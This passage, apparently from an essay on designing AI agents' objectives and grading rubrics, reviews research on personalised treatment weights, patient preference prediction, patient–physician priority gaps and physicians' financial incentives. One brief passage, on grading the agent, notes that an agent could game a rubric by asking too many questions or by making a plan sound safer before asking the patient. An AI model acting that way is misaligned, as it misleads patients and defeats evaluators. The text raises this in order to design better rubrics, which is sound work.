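Limits also have an advantage over simply giving risk a higher weight, because a limit still holds when the weights are wrong. People reveal their weights by choosing between fairly ordinary outcomes, so the weights may be wrong for an extreme option that an agent finds and nobody was asked about. This argument supports limits against rare and severe harms, such as a fatal combination of drugs, much more than it supports a floor that excludes a plan many informed patients would choose.

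Some limits are not technical matters that experts can settle. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles, some of whom had been homeless. The city had more than 75,000 homeless people and about 22,000 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. Their paper describes a system that aims to help as many people as possible leave homelessness for good, within limits on resources and on racial inequality.

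The policymakers saw two versions of the limit on inequality. One gives each racial group the same chance of receiving supportive housing, and the other the same chance of leaving homelessness successfully. Earlier research had found that a policy is very unlikely to achieve both. The difference matters in Los Angeles, where a committee found that Black clients received supportive housing at least as often as other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. Those interviewed were open to an AI tool that worked alongside human decision-makers but did not agree on its exact design. Experts can estimate how many people each version would help, but choosing between them requires a judgment about what is fair, and homeless people have at least as strong a claim to make that judgment as statisticians do.

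A limit on the average also raises the question of who should be made worse off to meet it. The question is unavoidable in an ambulance service, where callers compete for vehicles. In a clinic, a patient who wants plan B could fairly ask why she should accept plan A to improve an average across strangers. But the calculation above gave every patient the same weights. If a third of the patients would choose plan A for themselves, the agent could give each patient the plan they prefer and still meet the floor.

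## The case for letting each person set the weights

If some patients want plan A and others plan B, a clinic can often give each patient the plan they want. A common set of weights, even one the patients agreed on, would give some of them a plan they would have turned down. Supporters of personal weights therefore want the agent to find out what matters to each patient before it recommends anything. Experts would still estimate what each treatment does.

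Patients lose more under a common set of weights when more of them face a trade-off between outcomes. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, simulated patients choosing between two treatments with two outcomes. When only 10% of patients faced treatments that helped one outcome and harmed the other, common weights worked well unless they were badly wrong. When 45% or 80% faced this conflict, even slightly wrong weights could leave patients nearly as badly off as always receiving the worse of their acceptable treatments.

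### A treatment policy for every weighting

One solution is to work out the best treatments for every possible set of weights before meeting the patient. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, do this with records from clinical trials. With two goals, the reward is

r = (1 − δ)r₁ + δr₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores on the two goals and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second.

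The calculation starts with the last treatment decision. Each treatment's value changes in a straight line as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the best treatment at any δ is the one whose line is highest there. One example has four treatments, whose values determine the ranges in the last column.

| Treatment | Value if only the first goal counts | Value if only the second goal counts | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
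| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.43 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | Between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |

The algorithm then moves back one decision. For each earlier treatment, it averages over the conditions the patient might be in afterwards, assuming she then receives the best treatment for the same δ. It repeats this until it reaches the first decision.

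Lizotte and colleagues call the result "inverse preference elicitation". A doctor or agent can show the patient which range of weights favours each treatment, instead of asking for exact weights and returning one treatment. A patient with a δ of about 0.43 would learn that two treatments are almost equally good for her, so she could choose by cost or by how often she has to take the drug.

The researchers applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Because the trial assigned drugs at random, they could use the same records to estimate the best policy for any weighting. They weighed symptoms against body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. For patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, the estimated best drug was clozapine unless they cared strongly about body mass index. For those who had stopped their first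 drug because of side effects, olanzapine or risperidone was best for symptoms, depending on their severity, and ziprasidone was best for body mass index. Quetiapine was not the best choice under any weighting.

These results depend on which outcomes the researchers included. They describe clozapine as a last resort that is much more toxic than the alternatives, but a comparison of symptoms with body weight leaves out most of that harm. A patient can't prioritize an outcome that the calculation omits. Similarly, quetiapine might suit someone who cares about a third effect. The researchers also analysed quality of life, which may capture some of what the first comparison missed.

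### Offering several acceptable treatments

Laber and colleagues avoid weights by asking how large a difference in each of two outcomes would be clinically meaningful. Their rule recommends a single treatment if it is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise, it offers both treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient.

They also used the CATIE records, measuring symptoms and body mass index in percentile points and treating 5 points as meaningful. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the model estimated that olanzapine would leave a typical patient about 6.5 points better on symptoms than the other drugs but 8 points worse on weight, so the rule offered both options to every patient in this group. Among 56 patients whose first drug had not worked, clozapine improved symptoms by about 19 points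 and worsened weight by about 2, so most were offered only clozapine. Patients whose weight was in the healthiest quarter had more to lose on weight and were offered both options.

Earlier decisions are harder because their results depend on what the doctor and patient choose later. Laber and colleagues found 61,659 ways of making the second choice that were consistent with their rule and the data. They keep a first treatment on the list if it would be a reasonable start under at least one of these ways, which preserves choice but can leave a long list.

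Choosing the threshold is also a value judgement. If experts raised it from 5 points to 7, the typical patient in the larger group would no longer be offered olanzapine, because its 6.5-point advantage on symptoms would not count as meaningful. Someone who hears voices every day might value those 6.5 points more than anything else. Laber and colleagues chose their thresholds themselves, but a developer could ask patients what the smallest difference they would care about is.

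Someone must also choose a treatment from the set. In the simulations, the sets performed consistently across patients with different priorities, but the main comparison assumed that clinicians would pick the better treatment 75% of the time. An agent that offers two drugs and helps the patient choose still has to find out what she wants.

### Inferring weights from answers

According to Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, patients cannot realistically set the numbers in such a formula without special training. They describe an alternative developed by Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, which infers the weights from a questionnaire. With two outcomes, a treatment's value to a patient is

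w × symptom relief + (1 − w) × freedom from side effects

where w is her weight on symptom relief. A patient with a w of 0.75 cares three times as much about a point of relief as about a point of freedom from side effects.

The method first uses trial data to predict both outcomes of each treatment for a patient like her. A second model assumes that every patient has a hidden preference, h, which makes a "yes" to each question more or less likely:

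log-odds of "yes" to question j = aⱼ + bⱼh

aⱼ reflects how readily people say yes to the question, and bⱼ reflects how strongly the answer depends on h. The computer estimates h from the patient's answers, converts it into a w between 0 and 1, and picks the treatment with the highest value.

Butler and colleagues tested this on the first phase of CATIE, using nine of the ten yes-or-no questions that patients had answered about their attitudes to medication. The newer drugs tended to do better on symptoms, and perphenazine, an older drug, tended to do better on side effects. Recommendations based on patients' inferred weights fell between the two.

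The weak point is the step from attitudes to weights. The formula gives a patient with an h of 0 a w of exactly 0.5, but her answers to general questions about medication may not show whether she would trade one point of relief for one point of side effects. Asking her to choose between specific outcomes would give better evidence.

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) extend the method to several decisions and more kinds of question. They designed it around a chronic low back pain trial with at least 600 expected participants. Patients choose between two described scenarios 12 times, rank three outcomes, and later rate their satisfaction with treatment from 1 to 7. The satisfaction ratings are informative because a patient who is still unhappy after their pain has eased may care more about something else, such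 as being able to move.

The answers leave some uncertainty about each patient's weights, and the paper offers three ways to handle it. Suppose there is a 55% chance that a patient's weights on risk, function and lightness of burden are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in which case plan A scores 7.5 and plan B scores 6.4. There is a 45% chance that they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, in which case plan A scores 5.3 and plan B scores 7.0. Plan A is more likely to be her favourite. Plan B has the higher average score, 6.67 to 6.51, because she would lose more by wrongly receiving plan A. Plan B also has the better worst case, 6.4 to 5.3. The agent's developer has to decide which of these three criteria matters most.

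The new method beat several alternatives in simulations, including one that only maximized patients' reported satisfaction. But the simulated patients answered according to the same kind of model that the method fits, and real patients may not. The method also assumes that the recorded information captures every way preferences affect treatment results. It could go wrong if a patient who disliked her tablets stopped taking them without telling anyone.

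Preferences can also change with experience. Someone who has never gained weight on a drug may not know how much she will mind. The 2016 dissertation *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* therefore updates its estimate of a patient's preferences after each stage of treatment, based on how satisfied the patient is with earlier results.

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) infers patients' weights from clinicians' decisions instead of asking patients, on the assumption that clinicians are trying to do what is best for each patient. In one simulation, clinicians chose correctly for 60% of 100 patients. The inferred rule had an average value of 1.75, compared with 0.39 for the clinicians' own choices and 1.90 for the best possible rule. But the simulated clinicians made random mistakes, so this result does not show how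 the method handles a consistent bias. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician, for example, thought that caesareans were not in diabetic women's interests, and a model trained on her decisions would have learned that these women gave little weight to avoiding a difficult birth.

All these methods add up weighted scores, so each extra point on a goal adds the same amount to the total. But many people would tolerate mild dizziness and not dizziness that stops them driving. Shi and Knox defend the simple sum partly because designers can build such thresholds into the goals, for example by scoring the ability to drive separately. To do this, the designer has to know that driving matters to the patient, which is a reason to let patients add goals as well as set weights.

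### What the rubric would reward

A rubric that awards 10 points for recommending plan A doesn't fit this view, because the right recommendation depends on the patient. The rubric would have to reward the agent for explaining the options, asking what matters to the patient, and acting on the answer.

| What the agent does | Rubric that favours plan A | Rubric for personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends plan A without asking | Full points | No points |
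| Asks, then recommends plan A to everyone | Full points | Few points |
| Explains both plans, asks, and recommends the one that fits the answer | Full points only if the answer favours plan A | Full points |

A grader can't tell from one conversation whether the agent used the patient's answer. Developers could instead test the agent on pairs of simulated patients with identical medical records but different priorities. The choice between plans A and B changes when risk gets 57% of the weight, so the agent should recommend different plans to patients who give risk 40% and 70%, but the same plan to patients who give it 20% and 30%. Most of the points should depend on this test, because an agent that earned points for every question would learn to ask too many.

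Experts would still need to write criteria for the explanation. Otherwise, an agent could make plan A sound safer than it is, ask the patient what she wants, and receive a full score for acting on her answer.

A language model can ask these questions in ordinary conversation. Simulated users, like those used to train Zhou and colleagues' website agent, make it easier to score an agent because the developers know what each user is supposed to want. Real patients' weights aren't known in advance, but a trial could check whether the agent's estimate of them predicts patients' later choices between treatments, and whether patients still agree with the recommendation after learning how the agent reached it.

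### When a question is worth asking

Questions take time and effort, and someone who is in pain or frightened may find them hard to answer. The example of the uncertain patient gives a way to measure what a question is worth. Without asking, the agent's best choice is plan B, with an average value of 6.67. If it asked and learned her weights exactly, it would choose plan A 55% of the time and plan B otherwise, giving

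(0.55 × 7.5) + (0.45 × 7.0) ≈ 7.28

The answer is therefore worth about 0.6 points, and the agent should ask the question when the burden on the patient of answering is less than that. If one treatment is best under every plausible weighting, the answer is worth nothing by this measure. Lizotte and colleagues' method can identify such cases in advance.

This calculation leaves out the value of being consulted. One patient may want a say even when her answer won't change the recommendation, while another may prefer the doctor to decide. An agent could first ask people how much they want to be consulted. It should also let them skip questions, and tell them what it will assume if they do.

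### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious patient can't state her weights, and someone with advanced dementia may not be able to either. Relatives often have to say what the patient would have wanted. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping them with a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates a patient's wishes from her characteristics and from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material from the patient herself, such as her messages and past treatment decisions.

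Supporters argue that relatives can wrongly guess what the patient would want, may confuse the patient's wishes with their own, and can find the decision very distressing. If software predicts better, refusing to use it would lead more patients to receive treatment they would not have wanted.

Critics reply that a correct prediction is not the same as a choice. If 80% of people like this patient would refuse a ventilator, a predictor that recommends refusal for all of them is right 80% of the time, but every mistake affects someone who wanted to live on the ventilator. A daughter might be wrong more often overall than the predictor and still know that her mother was an exception. The statistics also reflect other people's reasons, which the mother may never have held.

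The personalised version answers part of this objection because it uses the patient's own words. However, she wrote her messages for other purposes and may not have agreed to this use. A joke about never wanting to grow old is poor evidence of whether she would want a ventilator. Researchers can test predictions on people who are still able to answer, but those people are imagining an illness, and living with a condition can change what people want, as earlier sections described.

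I think a predictor is best used as evidence that relatives can question, with the patient's advance consent where possible. The predictor should also show how uncertain its estimate is. Relatives may not need an exact estimate. To choose between plans A and B, they would only need to judge whether the patient would have given risk more or less than 57% of the weight.

### Personal and shared decisions

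Personal weights are most defensible when the results mainly affect the person who sets them. If one patient chooses a lighter treatment plan, her neighbour can still choose the stricter one. But residents of a street have to share one layout, so an agent that learns every resident's weights still needs a rule for combining them, as the previous section described.

An ambulance service could respond differently to each caller, but a vehicle sent to one is unavailable to the others. If callers set their own weight on speed, nearly all of them would have reason to set it as high as possible. The weights would then no longer help to rank the calls, so the service needs a common rule for ranking them. Other parts of the call are personal, such as whether a patient with a minor injury would accept a call from a nurse instead of an ambulance, or whether she agrees to go to hospital once the crew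 arrives.

Many decisions in a clinic are also partly shared. Suppose plan B needs two more hours of a nurse's time than plan A. A patient with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 values plan B by 1.7 points more. The clinic could subtract a charge, λ, for each hour, as the Indian health programme's algorithm did for phone calls, and the agent would then recommend plan B only if

1.7 > 2λ, or λ < 0.85.

The patient's weights would still count, but only after the clinic allowed for what other patients would lose. This assumes that a point means the same for everyone, although 1.7 points could be a convenience for one patient and determine whether another lives at home or moves into care. Patients who learned how the clinic counted these losses could also exaggerate their preference for plan B to get more of the nurse's time. The clinic would therefore need common rules for comparing patients' claims,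 even if each patient set her own weights.

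## How far professionals and the people they serve want different things

The more the priorities of patients and doctors differ, the more it matters which group writes an agent's objective. If both groups weighed outcomes the same way, the agent would behave the same whichever of them wrote the objective. People could still argue about who has the right to decide, but the answer would make little difference in the clinic.

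Professionals and the people they serve can differ in two ways. Suppose a patient would accept a slightly higher risk of stroke to get rid of her dizziness. Her doctor may know this and still think that preventing strokes matters more. Or the doctor may wrongly assume that she wants as much protection as possible. A conversation should correct the wrong assumption, but it may not resolve the disagreement about what matters more. A physician's rubric can contain both problems, because some criteria express the physician's own view of good care and others express a guess about what patients want.

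### Patients with several conditions

People with several long-term conditions face many trade-offs, because a drug for one condition can make another worse. In *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians regarding treatment*, Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 24 studies of what such patients and their clinicians put first. Half of the studies reported both groups' priorities, but only five measured how well the groups agreed.

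Three of the five studies, all German, found little agreement between older patients and their GPs. In each, a health assessment produced a list of the patient's problems, and the patient and the GP separately rated how much each problem mattered. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.11 and 0.18 in two of the studies. The third used a weighted version of kappa, which came to 0.06.

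The other two studies reported high agreement, but by lenient standards. In one, Swiss GPs guessed which conditions each patient would consider most important, so the study didn't measure whether GPs shared their patients' priorities. For 54.9% of 572 patients, the GP's first or second guess was in the same disease group as the patient's first choice.

The other was an American study of 1,169 patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. In 60% of cases, the patient and the clinician shared at least two of their top three concerns. The patients had eight conditions on average, and two people who each picked three out of eight at random would share at least two 29% of the time. Agreement was therefore well above chance, although every patient had the two conditions that both groups most often put at the top. The two groups also answered different questions, with clinicians naming the concerns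 most likely to affect the patient's health and patients naming the ones most important to them.

In the German studies, patients and GPs agreed about broad categories of problems, and both ranked problems with mood and daily function highly. They disagreed about which of a particular patient's problems mattered, apparently because they used different criteria. In one study, emotional impact was the strongest predictor of a patient calling a problem important, multiplying the odds by about 11. For GPs, the strongest predictor was a poor prognosis, which multiplied the odds by about 6. A GP in another German study described a patient who answered every attempt to discuss something else with "but my vertigo". The GP had run out of treatments for the vertigo and would have ranked it last.

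Four further studies asked older people to score four outcomes from 0 to 100. Of the 510 people who answered, 65% gave the highest score to keeping their independence, 17% to staying alive, 10% to relief from pain and 9% to relief from other symptoms. But 357 of them came from a single American study of volunteers, most of them at senior centres. Independence led by much less in the other three studies combined, where 39% put it first and 30% put staying alive first.

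There is no equivalent figure for clinicians. In a separate survey of 157 Swiss GPs about stopping drugs in frail patients, 98% named quality of life as a leading consideration and 96% named life expectancy, so their answers don't show which of the two they would give up if they had to choose.

Sathanapally and colleagues conclude that patients judge mainly by their experience of illness, while clinicians focus on longer-term risks. This is plausible but rests largely on interviews, and there are exceptions. For example, 12 of 15 Australian patients said they would refuse a drug for joint pain if it raised their risk of a heart attack by 10%.

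### Cancer treatment

*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 studies in which physicians and patients answered the same questions. Most were discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as survival, nausea and whether the drug is a tablet or an infusion. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature affects the choices.

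Physicians and patients both ranked a health benefit first in half of the 20 studies that reported rankings. The table below covers only the features they ranked differently.

| Type of feature | Ranked higher by patients | Ranked higher by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefit, such as longer survival | 11 | 9 |
| Treatment process, such as how often to take a drug | 11 | 5 |
| Adverse effects | 13 | 25 |

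Zhang and colleagues conclude that patients put more weight on health benefits and physicians put more on adverse effects. The evidence for the first claim is very weak, because a split of 11 to 9 is what coin tosses would typically produce. Even a split as uneven as 25 to 13 would happen by chance about 7% of the time if the features were independent. Many of the features come from the same studies, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the 7% figure suggests.

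Other studies in the review looked for the point at which people would switch from one treatment to another. These found larger gaps, with patients accepting more risk than physicians to avoid treatment in some studies and less in others. In a Canadian study of rectal cancer, patients would accept a 20% chance of the tumour growing back if they could avoid major surgery, while physicians would accept only 5%. In a Dutch study of endometrial cancer, patients would go without radiotherapy after surgery only if the recurrence rate was no higher than 2%, while physicians would do so at 10%.

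The method used to measure preferences can also reverse the result. An Australian study of bowel cancer measured how much patients and physicians would give up to have a smaller operation instead of a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients would give up more than physicians when measured by the time trade-off (17.2% compared with 13.4%), but much less when measured by the standard gamble (2.7% compared with 9.5%). A developer who uses a single study to weight an agent's objectives may therefore be reproducing an effect of the method.

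These averages also don't show how much patients differ from one another. A Canadian study asked 40 physicians and 153 patients with breast cancer what improvement in survival would justify five years on a hormone-blocking drug. Of the physicians, 82.5% answered between 1% and 5%, compared with 26% of the patients. Another 30% of patients would take the drug for an improvement of less than 1%, and 17% would want more than 20%. No physician gave either answer. The comparison is rough because there were so few physicians, but it suggests that a typical patient's preference would be a poor guide to what other patients want.

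Choice experiments are also limited because people can only choose between the features researchers list. Of the 142 features in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 44% were adverse effects and 6% concerned quality of life, so the independence that mattered so much to older people in the earlier studies could hardly have come first. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 choice experiments, both newer and older, on lung cancer alone and adds caregivers to the comparison, but it has the same limitation.

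Studies of real decisions are better evidence than studies of hypothetical ones. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* followed patients with advanced pancreatic cancer who had talked to an oncologist and then used an online guide to their options. Afterwards, 37% of patients preferred a different treatment from the one their oncologist preferred. The study was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 51%.

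The disagreement depended on what the patient wanted. When patients chose FOLFIRINOX, a combination of chemotherapy drugs, 7% of their oncologists preferred something else, compared with 90% when patients wanted supportive care without chemotherapy. The percentages imply that only about ten patients wanted supportive care alone, and that one of them had an oncologist who agreed. An agent trained to reproduce these oncologists' preferences would go against nearly all of those patients, even though its overall match rate of 63% might look acceptable.

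### Beyond cancer

The weight people give to benefit and harm can vary with the disease. In *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a choice experiment on cholesterol drugs with Chinese patients and physicians. The patients prioritized avoiding harm to the liver, while the physicians prioritized lowering LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. One possible reason for the patients' caution is that someone who feels well has little to gain today from a preventive drug, whereas someone with advanced cancer may have little to lose.

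The patients in this experiment also cared more than physicians about taking the drug by mouth and taking it less often. This matches the cancer review, where patients usually ranked the treatment process higher, and a 2017 review of choice experiments across many conditions, which Zhang, He and colleagues summarise. In the 2017 review, health-care providers gave more weight to outcomes such as mortality, while patients gave more to things such as waiting times and the treatment regimen. No single study establishes this pattern, but it recurs more consistently than any finding about which group is more willing to take risks.

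### When doctors guess wrong

The studies above mostly asked physicians what they would prefer themselves. A different body of work asks whether they know what patients prefer. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients’ preferences matter*, a report for the King's Fund, a British health charity, call a mistake of this kind a "preference misdiagnosis". They write the right treatment as

T = f(D_M, D_P)

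where D_M is the medical diagnosis and D_P is the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. An error in either can lead to the wrong treatment.

One example is Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, who dreaded surgery but had a mastectomy because her surgeon insisted. She later learned that a friend of the same age had chosen hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else before the cancer did any harm. Susan would have chosen the same if she had known about it. The operation went well and she never mentioned her regret, so her surgeon had no way to learn from the mistake. Someone who writes a rubric but never hears from patients has no way to find out about such mistakes either.

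The report also gives figures on the priorities of breast cancer patients. Doctors believed that 71% of patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter BMJ article by the same three researchers, repeats the figures.

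The figures come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (Lee, Dominik and colleagues, 2010), which surveyed patients and health-care providers to decide which facts and goals to cover in the questionnaires it was developing. Comparing the two surveys can show that providers as a group were mistaken about patients, but not how often individual surgeons misjudged their own patients, which is what the word "misdiagnosis" suggests. Mulley also helped to write the original study, and he declares consulting fees and royalties from decision aids, which are meant to correct such mistakes. The figures may still be right, but 71% and 7% need independent confirmation before anyone treats them as typical.

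A later and larger survey is more reassuring. *Measuring decision quality* surveyed 88 providers and 440 women who had recently had breast cancer, and found that 89% of the women had received surgery that matched their goals. The two results are compatible because a patient can correct her doctor's guess, and the same operation can suit several different goals. The women also reported their goals after treatment, when some may have come to want what they had already received.

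Doctors can predict patients' preferences well. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians completed a choice experiment as they thought patients would, using the same material as an earlier study of patients, and the two sets of results matched closely. For most conditions, however, earlier reviews found that physicians underestimate how much the characteristics of a treatment influence patients' decisions, as Dintsios, Chernyak and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention*. Physicians therefore seem to give the treatment process less weight than patients do and to underestimate how much patients care about it.

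Physicians' misjudgements of what patients want are easier to correct than disagreements about values. A developer can show physicians what patients said before the physicians write any criteria. If they still give the treatment process little weight, they disagree with patients about values, and somebody has to decide whose weights to use.

### What researchers choose to study

Patients and clinicians can also agree on what needs research while researchers study other things. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, examined 14 British partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agreed on the most important unanswered questions about a condition, such as asthma, stroke or eczema. They compared the treatments in those questions with those in a sample of 1,682 registered studies that recruited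 in the UK over roughly the same period. The percentages below include a correction from their erratum (2015).

| Type of treatment | Shared priorities of patients, carers and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, exercise, psychological therapy, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

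This gap is between researchers on one side and patients and clinicians on the other. It does not measure how far patients differ from clinicians, because each partnership produced one joint list. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. The partnerships removed questions that reliable reviews had already answered, so a well-studied drug would be less likely to appear on their lists. Some of their questions also call for studies that a register made up mostly of clinical trials would not include.

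Even so, the difference is large, and narrower evidence supports this. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* found that only about 20% of clinical research on kidney failure addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or close to dialysis and their caregivers. In the asthma partnership, asking revealed strong interest in breathing exercises, which a leading respiratory researcher said would not otherwise have emerged, and a randomised trial followed.

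This gap makes it riskier to base a rubric's points on the strength of the evidence. Such a rubric would include a lot about drugs and little about exercise or social care, even though both patients and clinicians would have asked for more on those two.

Trials can also miss what matters to patients. *It's not evidence, it's insight* examines how patients contribute to decisions at NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service. It gives the example of a new drug for psoriasis. Trials often measured the percentage reduction in affected skin, but patients said they cared whether the psoriasis was visible. A treatment that cleared the back but not the face could do well in such a trial and still disappoint patients.

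### Ambulances and streets

None of these reviews covers ambulance dispatch or town planning, where the evidence is too limited to quantify the gap. For many years, the main target for English ambulance services was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. PhOEBE, an English research programme, looked for measures that better reflected the care ambulance crews provide. In its interviews, patients and their spouses said they valued reassurance above all. They wanted a quick response partly because it ended their anxiety sooner.

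Response times matter to patients and the public too. When patient and public representatives chose performance measures for PhOEBE, they kept response time and added others, including pain relief and the correct ranking of calls. They seem to have wanted more criteria than the target provided.

An agent graded only on arrival times would get no reward for telling a frightened caller what was happening. But interviews and workshops don't measure how many extra minutes a caller would wait in return for better advice or a better-trained crew. Researchers could use a choice experiment to put that question to dispatchers, callers and the wider public in the same form.

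Some of the closest evidence for planning comes from a 2001 study in which the psychologists Brown and Gifford asked architects to predict how lay people would rate large modern buildings. The architects generally predicted badly. They made the same kind of error as a doctor who misjudges a patient, but about how buildings look rather than how a street works. The study doesn't show whether planners and residents would trade parking spaces for fewer injuries at different rates. To find out, researchers would have to show both groups the same layouts and injury figures, and include people who use the street but live elsewhere.

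### When one side writes the criterion

The direction of the gap between physicians' and patients' priorities differs between diseases and methods, so a developer can't correct a physician's rubric with a standard adjustment, such as adding 20% to the weight on side effects. That increase would move a rubric for cholesterol drugs towards what patients want but might move one for cancer drugs away from it.

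Changing who writes a criterion may not help much either if it still has a single right answer. In one study in the review by Zhang, He and colleagues, 175 American physicians and 456 patients with breast cancer judged whether six months of chemotherapy would be worthwhile for various gains in survival. Suppose a rubric rewards recommending chemotherapy when most of the rubric's writers think the treatment worthwhile, and rewards advising against it otherwise. The last two columns show the share of patients who would disagree with the rewarded advice.

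| Gain in survival | Physicians who think it worthwhile | Patients who think it worthwhile | Patients who disagree if physicians write the criterion | Patients who disagree if patients write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% | 57% | 43% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% | 21% | 21% |
| 12 months | 97% | 93% | 7% | 7% |

Whether professionals or patients write the criterion matters only for a gain of two months, and even then a criterion written by patients would be wrong for 43% of them. For a gain of one month, the two groups differ by 24 percentage points, but most people in each would decline treatment, so both would write the same criterion. The small gains therefore resemble GRADE's conditional recommendations, where the agent should earn its points for asking the patient, while for a gain of 12 months a default recommendation would suit most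 people. The patients came from a clinical trial and may have been keener on treatment than others, so the shares could differ elsewhere.

Who writes the criteria probably matters more for which ones are included. If each group works without the other, physicians may leave out how often a patient has to come to the clinic or whether she can still live by herself, and patients may leave out a risk that causes no symptoms until it is too late. Some patients in Sathanapally and colleagues' review, however, worried about high blood pressure for that reason.

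Care-plan forms can leave out the patient's own priorities. *Are care plans suitable for the management of multiple conditions?* (Young, Boyle and Mutch, 2016) examined 16 Australian templates that doctors use to plan long-term care with their patients. Twelve came with information from clinical guidelines already filled in, typically including the patient's goals. Six included a statement that the patient should agree to the goals, and only three included a step for deciding which goals came first. An agent graded on completing such a form could get full marks without learning that the patient's main worry was her vertigo. The rubric could require the agent to ask what troubles her most before filling in any goals, and could deduct points if her answer isn't in the plan.

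## Whether professional self-interest enters the standards

Some of the gap between professionals and patients may come from what professionals stand to gain. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to favour operations, and an agent could pick up that preference from a rubric he writes. Inspecting the rubric can't show whether he wrote a criterion for the patient's benefit or his own, because the wording would be the same. Professional interests could also enter a standard through loyalty to one's own speciality, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to protect the tasks the profession keeps for its own members.

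### Payment

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays doctors a standard fee for each service, adjusted for local costs. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas it used for this adjustment into 89. Fees rose in some places, mostly rural, and fell in others, mostly urban, for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used the claims of a 5% sample of patients from 1993 to 2005 to see what doctors did next. A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care, which economists express as an elasticity:

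change in care / change in fees = 3% / 2% = 1.5

The response built up over several years. Doctors provided about the same number of services but chose more intensive ones. Before the merger, areas that later gained had followed similar trends to those that later lost, which makes it more likely that the fees caused the change.

Cataract surgery and colonoscopy responded strongly to fees, while dialysis and cancer procedures barely changed. Among patients with heart disease, the extra care had no clear effect on deaths, hospital admissions or heart attacks, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The result shows that the amount of care doctors regard as normal depends partly on what it pays, especially when the patient could reasonably go without it. It doesn't prove that the extra care was wasteful, because doctors may have provided too little when fees were low.

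American obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, so childbirth is a closer test of whether self-interest affects individual decisions. Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, studied how obstetricians responded when a falling birth rate reduced their incomes in the 1970s. A 5% fall in income led them to raise the caesarean rate by 1 percentage point, according to the summary in *Physicians Treating Physicians* by Johnson and Rehavi (2016).

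The size of such effects is uncertain. A 1999 study by Gruber and two other economists estimated that each extra $100 paid for a caesarean by Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, raised the caesarean rate by 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data and found that other trends explained much of the relationship. Its estimate was about 1 percentage point for each extra $1,000 in current dollars.

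Johnson and Rehavi looked at patients who could judge the advice for themselves. In their model, an obstetrician recommends a caesarean when the patient's medical need passes a certain threshold. The simplest version of the model lowers that threshold by

π(1 − p) / 2p

where π is the extra profit from a caesarean and p is the probability that the patient knows whether she needs one. If π is 1, the threshold falls by 1.5 when p is 25%, by 0.5 when p is 50%, and not at all when the patient certainly knows. Obstetricians should therefore treat other doctors differently from the rest of their patients.

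The researchers tested this on first births in California from 1996 to 2005, comparing mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families. They separately analyzed hospitals owned by one health insurer, which paid 95% of its doctors a salary and bore the cost of each operation. The table gives the unadjusted caesarean rates.

| | Most hospitals, where a caesarean usually pays more | Insurer's hospitals, where it does not |
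|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were physicians | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Other mothers | 29.1% | 26.1% |

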